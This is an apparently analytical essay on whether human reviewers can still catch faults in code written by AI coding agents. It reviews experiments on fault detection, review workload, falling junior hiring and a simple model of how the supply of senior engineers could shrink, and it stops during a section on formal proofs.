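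Checking involves at least five steps. To catch the missing `await` in the online shop's code, a reviewer has to decide to look up how `refund_customer` is defined, understand that it is asynchronous, and notice that the line calling it is wrong. They then have to judge how serious the fault is, which means recognizing that customers are losing money and not just seeing a misleading message. Finally, they have to fix it and, ideally, search for the same mistake elsewhere.

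Reviewers can miss the same fault for different reasons, and they need different kinds of help. One who lacks the skill could reread the line and still not see the problem. One who lacks time may never open the other file, and one who isn't paying attention may approve the line because it looks sensible.

### Where checking fails

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the 39% result. The researchers gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in another two, and had a fault that the check missed in the remaining two. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

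One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the bug, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example that came with the task would not.

The researchers traced what people did with each of the 71 programs that had a hidden fault:

| What happened | Programs |
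|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Did more checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

The hardest step in checking the code was deciding what to look at. People failed to fix 43 faults, and in 34 of those cases they never produced any evidence that could have revealed the problem. In the 35 cases where a targeted check exposed the fault, they recognised it 30 times and fixed 26 of those 30.

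People also do most of the correcting in real work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents, looking for moments when developers objected to what the agent did. Where the records show how the problem was resolved, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly 91% of the time. This method finds only the problems that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many were missed.

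### Do better programmers find more faults?

The least tested part of the paradox of supervision is its premise that supervision takes skill. Dissanayake and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence for this premise. Programmers who rated their own Python as basic fixed two of 12 hidden faults (17%), those in between fixed about 39%, and those who rated it as advanced fixed eight of 14 (57%). Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference.

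If this pattern holds more widely, people need to know how to program to become good at checking an agent's code, and using agents a lot isn't enough. Even the advanced programmers missed six of their 14 faults. The groups were small, with only six people in the basic group and seven in the advanced group.

A German experiment also found that skill helped. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to find small faults in short Java programs. Each extra point of self-rated coding ability, on a five-point scale, went with about 37% less time per fault. But among people who rated themselves equally, each extra year of professional experience went with about 5% more time per fault. Years of experience are therefore a poor guide to who will review code well.

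These results give the premise moderate support. The two experiments agree, and it would be surprising if programming skill didn't help people find faults in code. But both relied on people's ratings of their own skill, and neither can show how much worse a reviewer would get after losing some of it. The researchers also planted the faults themselves. Today's agents may make rarer and subtler mistakes, spread across many files, which could make skill matter more or leave even skilled reviewers little chance of finding them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that formal research on how developers oversee agents is still lacking.

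### Does it help to know the code?

Oertel and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether people understand code less well when AI helps them write it. Each participant wrote one program by hand and another with a chat assistant running Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model. For a third problem, they only read the description. The researchers then added four faults to each of a participant's two programs and five to a ready-made solution to the third problem. A typical fault was a plus sign changed to a minus. Participants learned only then that they would have to search for faults.

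| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Familiarity with the code clearly helped people find faults. Those who used AI were less familiar with their program, but still knew it much better than a stranger would. People who copied more of the AI's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault. AI saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added only half a minute of searching for faults, so using it on these small programs seems worthwhile if the extra missed faults don't matter much.

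The experiment probably exaggerates how much familiarity helps people find real faults. The researchers added the faults after participants had finished their programs, so participants could spot lines that had changed. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Real mistakes are usually there from the start, so remembering the original code wouldn't expose them in the same way.

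Researchers have begun to call this loss of understanding "cognitive debt", because a developer who saves time now may have to spend it later learning how the code works. This debt can build up even if the developer's skills don't decline.

Many people who use agents are concerned about how well they can understand and review the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of developers said that understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written was very or extremely demanding, a larger share than for any other part of supervision. Twelve of the 21 experienced agent users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) worried about losing their understanding of their own codebase, and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review. Jahan and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of whom had trouble working out the reasons behind AI-generated code.

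#### When the author is a stranger too

Code review traditionally involves a reviewer and an author who knows the code well. If an agent writes the code and the engineer in charge barely reads it, both the engineer and the reviewer may be unfamiliar with it. One reviewer quoted by Baltes and colleagues felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another asked coworkers what their code did and refused to approve it when they didn't know.

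The German results give a rough idea of what this could cost. Suppose an author and a reviewer look for faults independently, and the reviewer has never seen the code. If the author wrote it by hand, the chance that both miss a given fault is:

$$(1-0.885)\times(1-0.669)\approx 4\%$$

If the author wrote the code with a chat assistant, the chance that both the author and the reviewer miss a fault is about 7%. If the author also hasn't read the code, it is about 11%. The real figures would be higher, because faults that one person misses are often hard for the other to find too. The calculation shows why a company can miss more faults even though its reviewers are as good as before.

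#### Can other developers maintain the code?

AI could also make checking harder by producing code that is hard for anyone to work with. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Developers first added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

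The new developers took about as long with either kind of code, and Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of what they produced. This is good evidence that other people don't struggle to maintain code written with AI assistants, at least when professionals use the assistants to add one feature. The assistants could still make code slightly easier or harder to maintain.

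The trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common, so the developers wrote more of the code themselves than many do now. It also couldn't show what happens when AI-written code builds up over years. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

The trial also didn't test whether AI users understand their own code, because everyone in the second phase was new to the program. Its results are therefore compatible with those of Oertel and colleagues. AI-assisted code can be as easy for a newcomer to work with as any other code, even if the person responsible for it knows it less well than if they had written it by hand.

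### Paying attention

Dissanayake and colleagues ran their six tasks in two rounds and showed participants their results after the first. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. They can't have become much better programmers in that time, and they were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose better checks and interpreted the results more accurately. One participant had been sure all three solutions were right, but began to suspect a trap after learning that one had failed.

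People may have improved partly because they got used to the tasks. Still, the improvement suggests that many had the skill to find a fault in the first round but didn't use it. Outside an experiment, a reviewer who misses a fault may not hear about it for months, if ever.

In 79% of the cases where people failed to fix a hidden fault, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on programs where they found the fault as on those where they didn't (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of that time must have gone on fixing it.

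An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short while. People fixed 12 of 24 programs with hidden faults that came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but the result is worrying because a good agent produces long runs of correct programs.

Labelling code as AI-generated may make reviewers spend longer on it without making them more thorough. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled sections for longer, by up to 60% for complex code, but their eyes moved across the code in the same way, which the researchers interpret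 as the same level of thoroughness. The study didn't measure whether reviewers found the faults planted in the code, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful.

#### Judging what matters

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge the seriousness of a fault, since neither of the fault-finding experiments asked them to. But irrelevant information can affect how people judge code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly told reviewers that the code's author was a beginner-level or very senior engineer, and that the author had or hadn't used AI. The author's supposed seniority biased the reviewers' ratings, but the supposed use of AI did not.

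*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) did find a bias against AI. In the study, 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two security fixes, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the fixes. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix. Those who switched had learned nothing new about the code, so their suspicion of AI didn't mean they were checking its work well.

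Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked for biased decisions in ordinary work. They watched 14 developers and students, who mostly used ChatGPT, and classified 2,013 of their actions, such as editing a line or pasting in a suggestion. They judged 48.8% of all the actions to be biased. The figure was 56.4% for actions involving a language model and about 44% for the rest. (The study's abstract gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model, but its own counts put that share at 46%.)

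When participants used AI, their most common bias was preferring a quick result even if it led to problems later. One participant pasted in ChatGPT's styling for a web page without being sure it would work, and broke the page. Another copied a whole program without reading it. When it failed, they did the same with a second AI tool.

These examples are convincing, but the percentages don't measure how often people made bad decisions. The researchers' definition of bias was broad enough to include thanking a chatbot. Developers later undid about 30% of their biased AI-related actions, nearly the same rate as for all their AI-related actions. And when Zhou and colleagues used the categories from an older study of programming without AI, they classified 47% of actions as biased, compared with 46% in the older study, so biased actions were already common before developers had AI.

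### What developers say about their checking

In Jahan and colleagues' survey, manual review was the most common way developers said they checked AI-written code, used by 78.1%, while 46.0% said they ran automated tests. But "manual review" could mean anything from an hour with the code to a glance at it. In the German experiment, ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described their method as "tests pass, zap, done".

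The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Only 3.6% of respondents said they rarely or never verified AI code, but 10.2% chose "rarely validate" when asked later how they validated it. And 63.5% agreed that developers may rely on AI-generated code without proper testing. Respondents may be describing their colleagues' habits more honestly than their own.

Asked about problems they had experienced, 64.2% of respondents chose reduced understanding of generated code, and 64.2% chose skill degradation or weaker problem-solving. The same percentage said that AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies. Jahan and colleagues caution that these answers don't show that developers' ability measurably changed. The survey recruited volunteers through social media and professional networks in one country, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

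### Too much code for a skilled reviewer

Jahan and colleagues interviewed a developer who had used AI to generate about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't opened every file. At 400 lines an hour and four hours a day, a careful reviewer would need about eight working weeks to read it all. Anthropic similarly estimated that its engineers would need 424 hours to read one week of their agents' output.

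Teams can run short of time to review code even when each change is small. A developer quoted by Baltes and colleagues said that six reviewers on their team received 30 pull requests a day, or five each. Another described a rule against reviewing any pull request of 500 lines or more. Under that rule, five pull requests could still add up to nearly 2,500 lines, which would take more than six hours to review at 400 lines an hour. Baltes and colleagues collected complaints about "AI slop", so these cases are probably worse than usual. But in Jahan and colleagues' survey, 48.9% of respondents also reported unrealistic expectations of productivity, and 47.4% reported lower-quality code review.

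A simple formula helps to separate a shortage of time from a shortage of skill. If a reviewer finds nothing in the code they don't read, then:

$$\text{share of faults found} = \text{share of code read carefully} \times \text{share of faults found in that code}$$

An expert who finds 80% of the faults in what they read, but has time to read only a quarter of the code, will find 20% of all the faults. A less skilled reviewer who finds half the faults in what they read, but has time to read all the code, will find 50%. If the expert's skill fell so that they found only 60% of the faults in what they read, their total would drop from 20% to 15%. With their original skill and enough time to read all the code, they would find 80%.

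Reviewers can improve on these figures by reading the riskiest code first. A quarter of a program may contain most of the places where a mistake would be serious, such as the code that handles payments or passwords. But choosing the right quarter takes skill, and most people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed at deciding what to look at. Skill can therefore matter more when there is too much to read.

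It isn't clear that rushed reviews are already letting through many more faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company with a "2x" mandate. Engineers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same program within a week after an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The records didn't show whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change, and counting fixes misses faults that nobody has noticed.

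A company could test whether its reviewers lack time by planting faults in code changes and giving a randomly chosen half of the reviewers twice as long to check them. If that half found many more faults than the rest, the company would need to give reviewers more time or less code, perhaps by limiting the size of changes. If the extra time made little difference, reviewers might need training, better knowledge of the program, or a reason to be suspicious.

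Shortages of time and skill can also make each other worse. A reviewer who has time to skim 30 changes but not to investigate any of them gets very little practice at finding faults, and after years of this may lack the skill to find them.

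## Will there be enough experienced engineers later?

Most of the senior engineers who check AI-written code today started as juniors, and companies will need to replace them as they retire or change careers. If AI leads companies to hire fewer juniors now, there could be too few seniors in ten or fifteen years, even if the juniors they do hire learn as well as before. Allan (2026) warns in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs* that AI tools threaten the supply of people able to oversee autonomous systems.

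### Companies say they are hiring less

The newest evidence comes from *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026), a November study by Anthropic based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mainly to roll out the tools.

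About a third of the reductions came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. Most of the others came from companies that planned to expand without hiring the extra people they would once have needed. One startup said it would need four times as many people without AI, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about the study. Jobs that a company never advertises don't appear in any count of layoffs.

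One company decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. The company may get its figures sooner, but fewer of its people will know how those figures can be wrong.

The interviews show how managers explain their decisions, but not how common those decisions are. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose companies for their variety, not to represent the economy. The interviewees were also talking to their AI supplier, and some may have cited AI as their reason for hiring less because it sounded better than weak sales. The two-thirds figure also includes reduced hiring of experienced people, so it doesn't measure the loss of junior jobs.

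Some of the missing jobs may be outside the United States. Nine of the companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and Faisal reports that offshore contractors were particularly affected. American employment data would not include many of these workers.

Anthropic has reduced juniors' share of its technical hires from 27% to 9%, but the company has also tripled in size, so it may not be hiring fewer juniors.

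### What payroll records show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in the more and less exposed groups.

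Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers express the difference as the shortfall from where employment would be if it had kept pace:

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%$$

The shortfall has widened since July 2025, when it was 15%. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

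Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others. This matches what managers told Anthropic. The people affected are therefore largely those who never got a first job or the mentorship that comes with one.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Claude to do tasks for them, and the researchers found no similar fall where people mainly used it to help them work through tasks themselves. Coding agents have moved software work towards having AI do the tasks, but the 19% figure covers all exposed occupations and doesn't measure how many junior engineers are missing.

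Fortune (2026) reports that total employment in the most exposed occupations fell by only 0.2% in the year to April 2026, according to the same research group's online dashboard. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large fall in their employment hardly affects the total. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

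### Is AI the cause?

Several other changes affected the job market around the time ChatGPT was released. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then slowed their hiring. A US tax change in 2022 stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs, which made engineers more expensive to employ.

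Hiring totals alone can't separate these causes. Scheid (2025) reports that American information companies, which include much of the technology industry, made nearly 44% fewer hires in October 2025 than in January 2022. But January 2022 was ten months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT didn't cause all of the fall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations by comparing occupations that differed in their exposure to AI but were similar in other respects. In companies with records going back to 2018, employment growth for 22–25-year-olds was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

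| Possible explanation | How the researchers tested it | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to them | 18 points |
| Technology over-hiring, or the tax change | Left out computer occupations, then technology companies | Nearly the same, then slightly smaller |
| Remote work | Allowed for how much remote work each occupation offers | 15 points |
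| Changes in graduates' skills or job market | Allowed for the share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| Interest rates, remote work and education together | Allowed for all three | 8 points, possibly chance |

The interest-rate result is fairly convincing, because the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the researchers took each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates from a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues, whose estimates are based on earlier rate changes and mostly reflect effects on industries that make goods. These estimates may not capture how higher rates affect a software company that depends on investors.

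The gap remains when the researchers leave out programmers, so over-hiring of programmers can't explain what happened to young people in other exposed jobs. But it could still explain much of what happened to young programmers. The same is true of the tax change. The payroll study is therefore better evidence that AI is reducing junior hiring in general than that it is doing so in software.

Education is the hardest explanation to rule out, because almost all jobs with a high share of graduates are exposed to AI. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might hire fewer of them regardless of AI. But AI may affect graduates' jobs because it can supply much of what people learn from courses and textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the 18-point and 9-point estimates as the ends of a range.

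Young people's jobs in exposed occupations also grew unusually fast early in the pandemic and had begun to fall back before ChatGPT was released. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points had brought it back to its pre-pandemic level by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, so a return to normal can't explain them.

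The payroll figures may also exaggerate the national change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in ADP's payroll records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5 points to one of about 1 point in the other direction. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs.

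Other researchers compare companies that adopt AI with companies that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found fewer people entering junior roles. Comparing companies this way rules out causes that affect them all equally, such as a rise in interest rates. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and a shortage of money might lead a company both to adopt it and to stop hiring juniors. Companies may also cut hiring before they adopt AI because they expect AI to improve.

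Such comparisons also give conflicting results. BrightHire, which sells recruitment software, describes a study that combined LinkedIn's hiring data with GitHub's records of which companies used Copilot. Companies that adopted it hired more engineers, including more experienced ones. That could mean AI makes engineers worth hiring, or that growing companies are more likely to buy AI tools. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, so it benefits from the first interpretation.

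A March 2026 paper by two Anthropic economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22–25, according to TechInformed. Switzer, an Australian financial site, reports that the economists also gave some less worrying explanations. Young people may be staying in their current jobs, taking jobs in other occupations, or returning to study. But if graduates go into other occupations instead of engineering, there will still be fewer senior engineers later.

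Companies have other reasons to be cautious about hiring. Goldman Sachs found that the companies that talked most about tariffs had cut job openings disproportionately (Fortune, 2025). Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly accounted for such causes by comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company. Young people's employment still tended to fall in the more exposed jobs, though the estimates were less precise.

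AI has probably reduced junior hiring in exposed occupations. Managers say it has, and several of the alternative explanations account for little of the gap. The size of the effect on hiring of junior engineers is much less certain.

### Why a company may train too few people

Even without AI, a company may train fewer engineers than would be best for the industry. It pays for the training, but a trained engineer can take the skills to another employer, as many did at the online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied.

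Suppose a junior engineer's salary and teaching cost a company $300,000 over two years, and the junior does $200,000 worth of useful work. Training then costs the company $100,000. It later increases the value of the engineer's work by $240,000, but the company gets only $80,000 of this. The rest goes to the engineer in higher pay or to later employers. The company therefore loses $20,000, although everyone together gains $140,000.

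If the junior accepted $30,000 less pay over the two years, the company would come out $10,000 ahead and the junior would benefit too. But some people can't afford the pay cut. An engineer could instead agree to repay part of the cost if they left early, though such agreements can trap people in bad jobs.

### When routine work pays for teaching

Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model apprenticeship as an exchange of a novice's work for an expert's teaching. The novice has too little money to buy the expert's knowledge and may leave after acquiring it, so the expert teaches gradually while the novice does routine work. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) describes how Garicano and Rayo's 2025 paper extends this model to examine whether apprenticeships can survive AI.

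AI can undermine the trade by doing the routine work more cheaply. In the example above, suppose agents can do the junior's $200,000 worth of work for $80,000. The company would then pay no more than $80,000 for it, so the cost of training rises from $100,000 to $220,000 and the total gain from training falls from $140,000 to $20,000.

If juniors' routine work is worth less, training them costs more, both to the company and to society, so part of any fall in training would be reasonable. The number of juniors companies hired in 2022 is not necessarily the right number.

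But AI may also make trained engineers more valuable, since one of them can direct many agents. If the later benefit doubled to $480,000, training would be worth $260,000 in total after costs, more than before AI. The company's third of the benefit would be $160,000. Even if the junior still accepted $30,000 less pay, the company would spend $190,000 and lose $30,000, so it would turn down the training even though everyone else would gain more from it than before.

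This outcome depends on the numbers. A junior who expects a much better career might accept another $30,000 less in pay, enough for the company to break even. Companies would also keep training juniors if AI let them do more valuable work while learning, or if it reduced the time seniors spent teaching. The argument fails altogether if people can learn the job without working alongside an expert.

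So far, companies have hired fewer young people, but the payroll records don't show companies and juniors agreeing on lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and young people's starting salaries. Salaries may take longer to adjust, and the data leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in software.

### Who learns from whom

Garicano and Rayo model one expert and one novice. Ide considers the whole economy, where technology changes which novices work with which experts. Much of what experts know is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working with someone who has it. Each generation's skill therefore depends on whom it learned from, and that skill affects long-run economic growth.

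Suppose a company's best engineers are the first to replace their junior assistants with agents. The company might still hire ten juniors a year, so counting junior jobs would not reveal the problem, but those juniors would learn from its weaker engineers and have less to pass on when they became seniors. If the weaker engineers replaced their assistants first instead, the remaining juniors would have better teachers than before.

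Ide assumes that working together is an important way to pass on knowledge and that other sources don't fully replace it. AI could reverse the conclusion by teaching novices what only the best experts used to know. The experiments described earlier suggest that whether it does may depend on how people use it. Ide also cites work by Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) on the related danger that AI agents reduce people's effort to learn and the stock of public knowledge shrinks.

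### A hundred senior engineers

A simple example shows how slowly a shortage would develop. An industry has 100 senior engineers, and 8% leave each year. Ten juniors start each year, and eight of them become senior after five years. These eight replace the seniors who leave, so the total stays at 100.

Now suppose companies cut their intake of juniors to a third. For five years, the number of seniors doesn't change, because the juniors hired before the cut are still finishing their training. After that, only about 2.7 new seniors arrive each year:

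$$S_{t+1}=0.92\,S_t+2.67$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of seniors in year $t$. The table shows the result and how much work each senior would have to supervise compared with today. The last column assumes that the total work to supervise grows by 5% a year.

| Years after the cut | Seniors | Work per senior if the total stays level | Work per senior if the total grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
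| 5 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 77 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 62 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 52 | 1.9 | 5.1 |

Fifteen years after the cut, about 62 seniors remain, and each has to supervise 1.6 times as much to keep capacity level. If the work grows by 5% a year, each has to supervise more than three times as much, compared with about twice as much if companies had not cut their intake. The number of seniors eventually levels off at 33.

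A cut of two-thirds is much larger than anything in the payroll records. If companies instead cut their intake by a fifth, close to the 19% shortfall in young people's employment, about 89 seniors would remain after fifteen years, which would be a manageable problem.

#### Correcting the mistake

Companies can't repair a shortage quickly. Suppose they notice it after ten years, when there are 77 seniors, and immediately go back to hiring ten juniors a year. The number of seniors still falls to 62 over the next five years, because the new juniors aren't ready. Ten years after that, it has recovered only to about 84.

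Teaching also becomes harder. At the start, the 100 seniors were training about 50 juniors, or one for every two seniors. With only 62 seniors, 50 juniors would be about four for every five seniors, who are already supervising more AI work than before.

Companies might also hire too many juniors once the shortage becomes obvious. Friebel and colleagues (2026) modelled how AI changes the number of juniors that companies want for each senior. In their model, this change can cause hiring freezes, followed by swings in hiring as companies adjust.

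#### What would change the result

The example is sensitive to assumptions about how people learn and how long they stay. This table changes some of them:

| Assumption | Seniors after 15 years |
|---|---|
| Intake cut to a third, as above | 62 |
| Intake cut to a third, but new juniors need three years of training instead of five | 65 |
| Intake cut to a third, but only 6% of seniors leave each year from year five | 74 |
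| Intake cut to two-thirds instead of a third | 81 |
| Intake not cut, but only five in ten new juniors become senior | 79 |
| Intake cut to a third, and only half of new juniors become senior | 55 |

Faster learning helps little by itself. If new juniors need only three years of training, they become seniors two years earlier, but there are still too few of them. Faster learning could matter much more if it made training cheaper and so persuaded companies to hire more juniors. If companies then cut junior hiring only to two-thirds of its previous level, and training still took three years, about 86 seniors would remain.

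How well juniors learn can matter as much as how many of them companies hire. If companies kept hiring ten juniors a year but only half became capable seniors, because AI did too much of their work, about 79 seniors would remain after fifteen years. This shortage would be harder to notice because hiring wouldn't fall, and promoting the other juniors anyway could hide it.

Companies would need fewer seniors if they had better tools for checking code. If the amount of work stays level, tools that cut the time per check by 38% would make up for the loss of 38 seniors at year fifteen. If the work grows by 5% a year, the cut would have to be 70%. Such savings are possible, particularly if automated checks can replace some human reading, but they would help only if the tools caught the faults that matter and people weren't simply spending less time looking.

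Higher pay would also help. As seniors became scarce, companies would pay them more, and some would retire later or return to the profession. The table includes this effect by reducing the share who leave from 8% to 6%, which raises the number who remain from 62 to 74. Higher pay would also attract more people to the career, but they would still need time to learn.

### Who gets the savings and who bears the loss

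Suppose the 100 seniors all work for one company. In the first five years after cutting its intake, the company saves about 100 years' worth of junior salaries. It still has 100 seniors, who spend less time teaching and more directing agents. The savings appear in its accounts, and the increase in each engineer's output appears in its productivity figures. The size of current productivity gains is disputed, but companies at least measure them.

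The loss begins in year six, and nobody records it as a result of the original decision. The managers who made that decision may have moved on by then, and a shortage of senior engineers could look like an ordinary recruitment problem.

Other companies also bear part of the loss. By year fifteen, the company has produced about 53 fewer seniors than it otherwise would have. It is short of 38 itself, and the other 15 or so would already have left, many to work elsewhere. The company can fill its own gap by hiring seniors that other companies trained. That works if few companies cut their intake, but if they all do, they will be competing for the same 62 people.

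A company therefore has reason to hire fewer juniors even if its managers expect a shortage. If it kept training them to help prevent the shortage, it would pay the whole cost while competitors shared the benefit. A company has more reason to keep training juniors if it is large, keeps its engineers for a long time, or has software so unusual that outsiders would take years to learn it.

Some employers are redesigning junior work instead of eliminating it. Huxiu describes a law firm in Anthropic's interviews that uses AI to draft some documents. Its junior lawyers now review the drafts with senior lawyers so they still develop judgement. A software company could do the same with code written by agents, although this would take up some of the time the agents had saved senior engineers.

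*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) argues that this kind of training won't happen by itself, so companies and universities have to design it. It proposes that universities require some courses whose aims students can't meet by having AI do the work. Employers would give juniors small tasks as steps in their development, even when an agent could do them faster.

The same paper points to nuclear power, where US regulators require licensed operators to train regularly in simulators for emergencies they rarely face. Every plant has to pay for this training, so none can save money by leaving it to the others. A similar rule for software would be harder to write, because most programs are much less dangerous than a reactor and engineers generally don't need a licence. It would make the most sense for software whose failure could kill people or shut down essential services.

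## Will human checking still be needed as AI improves?

A shortage of senior engineers in fifteen years would do little harm if they were no longer needed to check AI's work, and there are good reasons to think they might not be. Early programmers set physical switches or wrote assembly language, which spells out individual machine instructions. Few programmers do either now, and losing those skills caused no disaster. AI may also be improving faster than people lose their skills. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks roughly tripled in six months. And people may not need to read code at all if tests, AI reviewers and mathematical proofs can establish that it works.

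AI could also take over the checking before anyone notices a shortage of senior engineers. In the example of 100 senior engineers, their number stayed level for five years after companies cut junior hiring.

### Why programmers could forget assembly language

Compilers are dependable partly because a programming language defines what each program should do. If the compiled version does something else, the compiler is wrong and its makers can fix it for everyone. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler for the language C. Its developers proved that each kind of statement keeps its meaning when compiled, and therefore that whole programs do too.

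A request in English leaves some of the program's behavior undecided. Suppose the manager of the online shop asks an agent to let customers cancel their orders. The manager hasn't said whether customers can cancel after the parcel has left, or whether the refund includes the delivery charge. The agent has to choose, and two sensible programs could behave differently. Making the agent produce the same program every time wouldn't help, because the manager still wouldn't know which choices it contained. Somebody has to notice them, though they might do so by trying the program rather than reading its code.

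Programmers who gave up assembly language kept practising most of their other skills, because they still wrote and debugged programs in a more convenient language. Someone who hands whole tasks to an agent may stop writing and debugging altogether. The move away from assembly shows that people can safely drop the lowest layer of a skill, but it is weak evidence that they can safely drop the rest.

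### Better models, but more code

Better models reduce the need for checking only if mistakes become rarer faster than output grows. Suppose agents make 100 changes a week, ten contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch six of those, so four get through. Later, the agents make 1,000 changes a week. The share with a serious fault has fallen from 10% to 2%, but there are now 20 faults a week. If the reviewers are busier and out of practice, and again catch only six, 14 get through. If only 0.2% of the changes were faulty, there would be two faults a week, so fewer would get through than at the start even if reviewers missed both.

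Models also improve unevenly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. If this early impression from one commentator is right, engineers may need to spend less time checking whether code works and more time checking whether it does what they meant.

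### What a proof guarantees

A test shows that a program works for particular inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input that its assumptions allow. Formal proofs use a language that a program called a proof checker can verify step by step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it. This makes proofs especially attractive for checking AI, because a valid proof is equally good whether or not the model that wrote it is reliable.

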